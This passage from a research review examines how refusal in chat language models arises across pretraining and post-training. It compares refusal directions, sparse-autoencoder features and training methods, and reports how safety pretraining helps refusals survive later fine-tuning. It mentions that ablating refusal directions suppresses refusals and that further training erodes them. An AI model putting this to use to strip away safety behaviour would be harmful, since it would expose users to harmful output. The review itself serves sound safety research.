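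A change in training can also produce several working refusal directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* trained Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models with a method designed to do this. Each final model had two or three directions that could each, on its own, reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 10%. The single dominant direction in most chat models therefore results partly from how developers train them.

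### Different training methods on the same base model

If post-training only amplified a refusal mechanism from pretraining, different training methods should strengthen roughly the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of three models with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

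For each model, the table shows the share of 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, that drew a harmful reply, and the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
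| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In all three models, the training methods' refusal directions diverged from one another and from the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions, which still had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in Gemma's late layers.

The training method also changed which components most affected refusal. Under supervised fine-tuning, the most influential component in Llama was an attention head that suppressed refusal. Under fine-tuning with reasoning, it was an MLP that promoted refusal, and under ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. One base model can therefore develop quite different refusal circuits, which is hard to explain if post-training only strengthens an existing one.

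Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. ORPO requires pairs of good and bad answers, so its training examples differed from those used for the other methods. The models trained on reasoning also often wrote out their reasoning before answering, so their activations at the end of the prompt may reflect the start of that reasoning more than a decision to refuse. This could make their refusal directions look more distinctive than they are.

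Base Qwen3 gave about half as many harmful replies as the other two base models and refused more harmless prompts, so post-training had less refusal to add.

### Old features with new triggers

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that chat models reuse base-model features. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, extracting 65,536 features for each layer they studied. They then used the same features to reconstruct the chat versions' activations. On ordinary text, the reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse than for the base models, so most of what the chat models represent can be built from base-model features.

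However, the features were often active on different tokens. On the tokens where base and chat activations differed most, the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift", meaning that post-training changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested whether drift could explain refusal. It listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. The features on each list were then combined into the closest possible approximation of the chat model's refusal direction, and each approximation was used to steer the chat model.

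| Features chosen from | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

All the features came from the base model's autoencoder, but most of the ones that controlled refusal were not those that responded most to harmful requests before chat training. This suggests that chat training in Gemma 2 2B reused existing features for refusal rather than amplifying the ones that already responded to harmful requests.

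One objection is that, with 65,536 features to choose from, some combination could approximate almost any direction, including an entirely new one. The features chosen from the base model's activations are partial evidence against this, because 64 features from the same list produced a much worse approximation.

The better approximation has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captures only about 26% of that direction's squared length, and the rest could be new. But ablating this approximation suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the full direction, so the missing part may matter little. The prompt format may also have affected which features appeared on each list, since the base model received a plain instruction and the chat model received one in its chat template.

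### The last stretch of pretraining

Pretraining can also affect refusal without making the model refuse more at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of OLMo-2 1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source: general web text, web text with a different filter, discussions of values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

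All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, followed by the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The pairs rewarded general helpfulness and did not target safety. Lu and colleagues repeated both stages three times for each copy.

After supervised fine-tuning, the copy that had ended on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy that had ended on safety text refused 88.2%. None of the other copies differed significantly from the safety copy. DPO then reduced refusal by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. After DPO, the safety copy refused significantly more often than every other copy except the one trained on synthetic educational text.

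Further experiments compared how much refusal the two copies lost under other kinds of training, and repeated the DPO comparison on a second model:

| Model and later training | Points lost after web text | Points lost after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B, reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-2 1B, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
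| Pythia 1B, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In the reinforcement learning runs, both copies learned the mathematical task equally well, so the safety copy did not keep its refusals by learning less.

The safety text had to come last to protect refusal from DPO. DPO lowered refusal by an average of about 36 points across three sets of harmful requests when filtered web text followed the safety text, and by about 21 points when the order was reversed. Copying of refusal phrases probably doesn't explain the protection, because the text about values and AI conduct contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

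Supervised fine-tuning taught all these models to refuse, and the last part of pretraining affected how well refusal survived further training. None of the three accounts, in its simplest form, predicts this. Counting refusals after supervised fine-tuning would not have revealed the effect of pretraining.

Lu and colleagues did not find the internal cause. With one run per copy, DPO changed the weights of the two copies by almost the same amount, and measurements along a refusal direction did not clearly distinguish them. Ablating the refusal direction in both copies would show whether safety text also makes refusal harder to remove this way.

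The effect may be small in released models. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the experiment began at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points when it began at 504 billion, and about 0.5 when it began at 4 trillion, where 500 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the total. The OLMo safety copy also refused more harmless requests. A classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were, so the evidence that the safety text preserved refusals is clearer than the evidence that it reduced harm.

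### Adding and removing safety text

Other experiments changed much more of the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models whose developers added several kinds of safety text to the data. They then instruction-tuned all the models with safety examples, and finally fine-tuned them on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table shows how often the final models complied with harmful requests.

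| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of less severe unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| With dialogues that refuse harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With texts on moral education as well | 20.0% |

Compliance was close to zero in both the standard and the safety-pretrained models after instruction tuning, and the large differences appeared only after the mathematics training. As in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, pretraining affected how well refusal lasted.

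Safety text also made the base model itself less likely to produce harmful text. On harmful prompts written as text to continue, the standard base model produced harmful text 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Developers can therefore put much of a model's safe behaviour into pretraining, as the amplification account requires. This result does not show that the developers of Qwen or Gemma did so.

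Training only on the safest text made models slightly more compliant, which complicates the idea that filtering explains why some base models refuse. Filtering raises the proportion of refusals in the training data only if it keeps them, and a filter that deletes every page on a harmful subject would probably delete the refusals and warnings too.

Removing text on a subject from pretraining data can help a model learn to refuse questions about that subject later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical tokens from the pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. These models refused health questions substantially more often than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Leaving the tokens in the text but not training the models to predict them gave little or no benefit. Health questions may have looked unfamiliar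 to a model that had never read medical text, which would make them easier to group together and refuse.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. The medical experiment tested, immediately after refusal training, whether models refused requests about the subject that the researchers had removed. The safety experiment tested whether models still refused many kinds of harmful requests after training on an unrelated task.

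### How the answer varies between models

No single account fits every model family.

| Model | Best-supported account | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Amplification | The base model often refuses, and ablating either model's direction removes most refusals in the other |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mixed | The base model's refusals depend on the chat model's direction, but the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model |
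| Gemma 2 2B | Reuse | Base-model features control refusal, but most were not among those that responded most to harm before chat training |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reuse or construction | The base model sometimes refuses, but its direction has little effect in the chat model |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B | Construction | The OLMo-2 base model seldom refuses, and the OLMo-3 base model has only a weak precursor of the chat model's direction |

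*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports limited base-to-chat transfer, and the entries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B rely on that result. Differences in prompt format and token position could partly explain why the transfer was limited.

The variation most likely comes from pretraining data. Galichin and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on base Qwen2.5 models worked almost equally well on the chat versions, and they attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. A base model trained on many assistant dialogues can learn to refuse from them. The OLMo and Pythia experiments suggest that a model pretrained on little of this text can still quickly learn to refuse during supervised fine-tuning.

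Amplification is easier to test than the other two accounts because it predicts that the base model already refuses through the same mechanism. Reuse and construction are harder to tell apart. Suppose post-training makes an existing apology feature activate on requests about weapons. The feature comes from pretraining and its connection to weapons comes from post-training, so either label would be reasonable. Even in OLMo-3, where the case for construction is strongest, the new refusal mechanism operates in a model that learned to represent moral content long before.

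Researchers could measure how much each stage contributes by pretraining several base models with different amounts of text about harm and about refusal, giving them identical refusal training, and comparing the resulting directions. Nearly identical directions would suggest that refusal training constructs the direction. If the direction varied with the amount of text about harm, even in base models that never refused, that would suggest that refusal training reuses what the model learned in pretraining.
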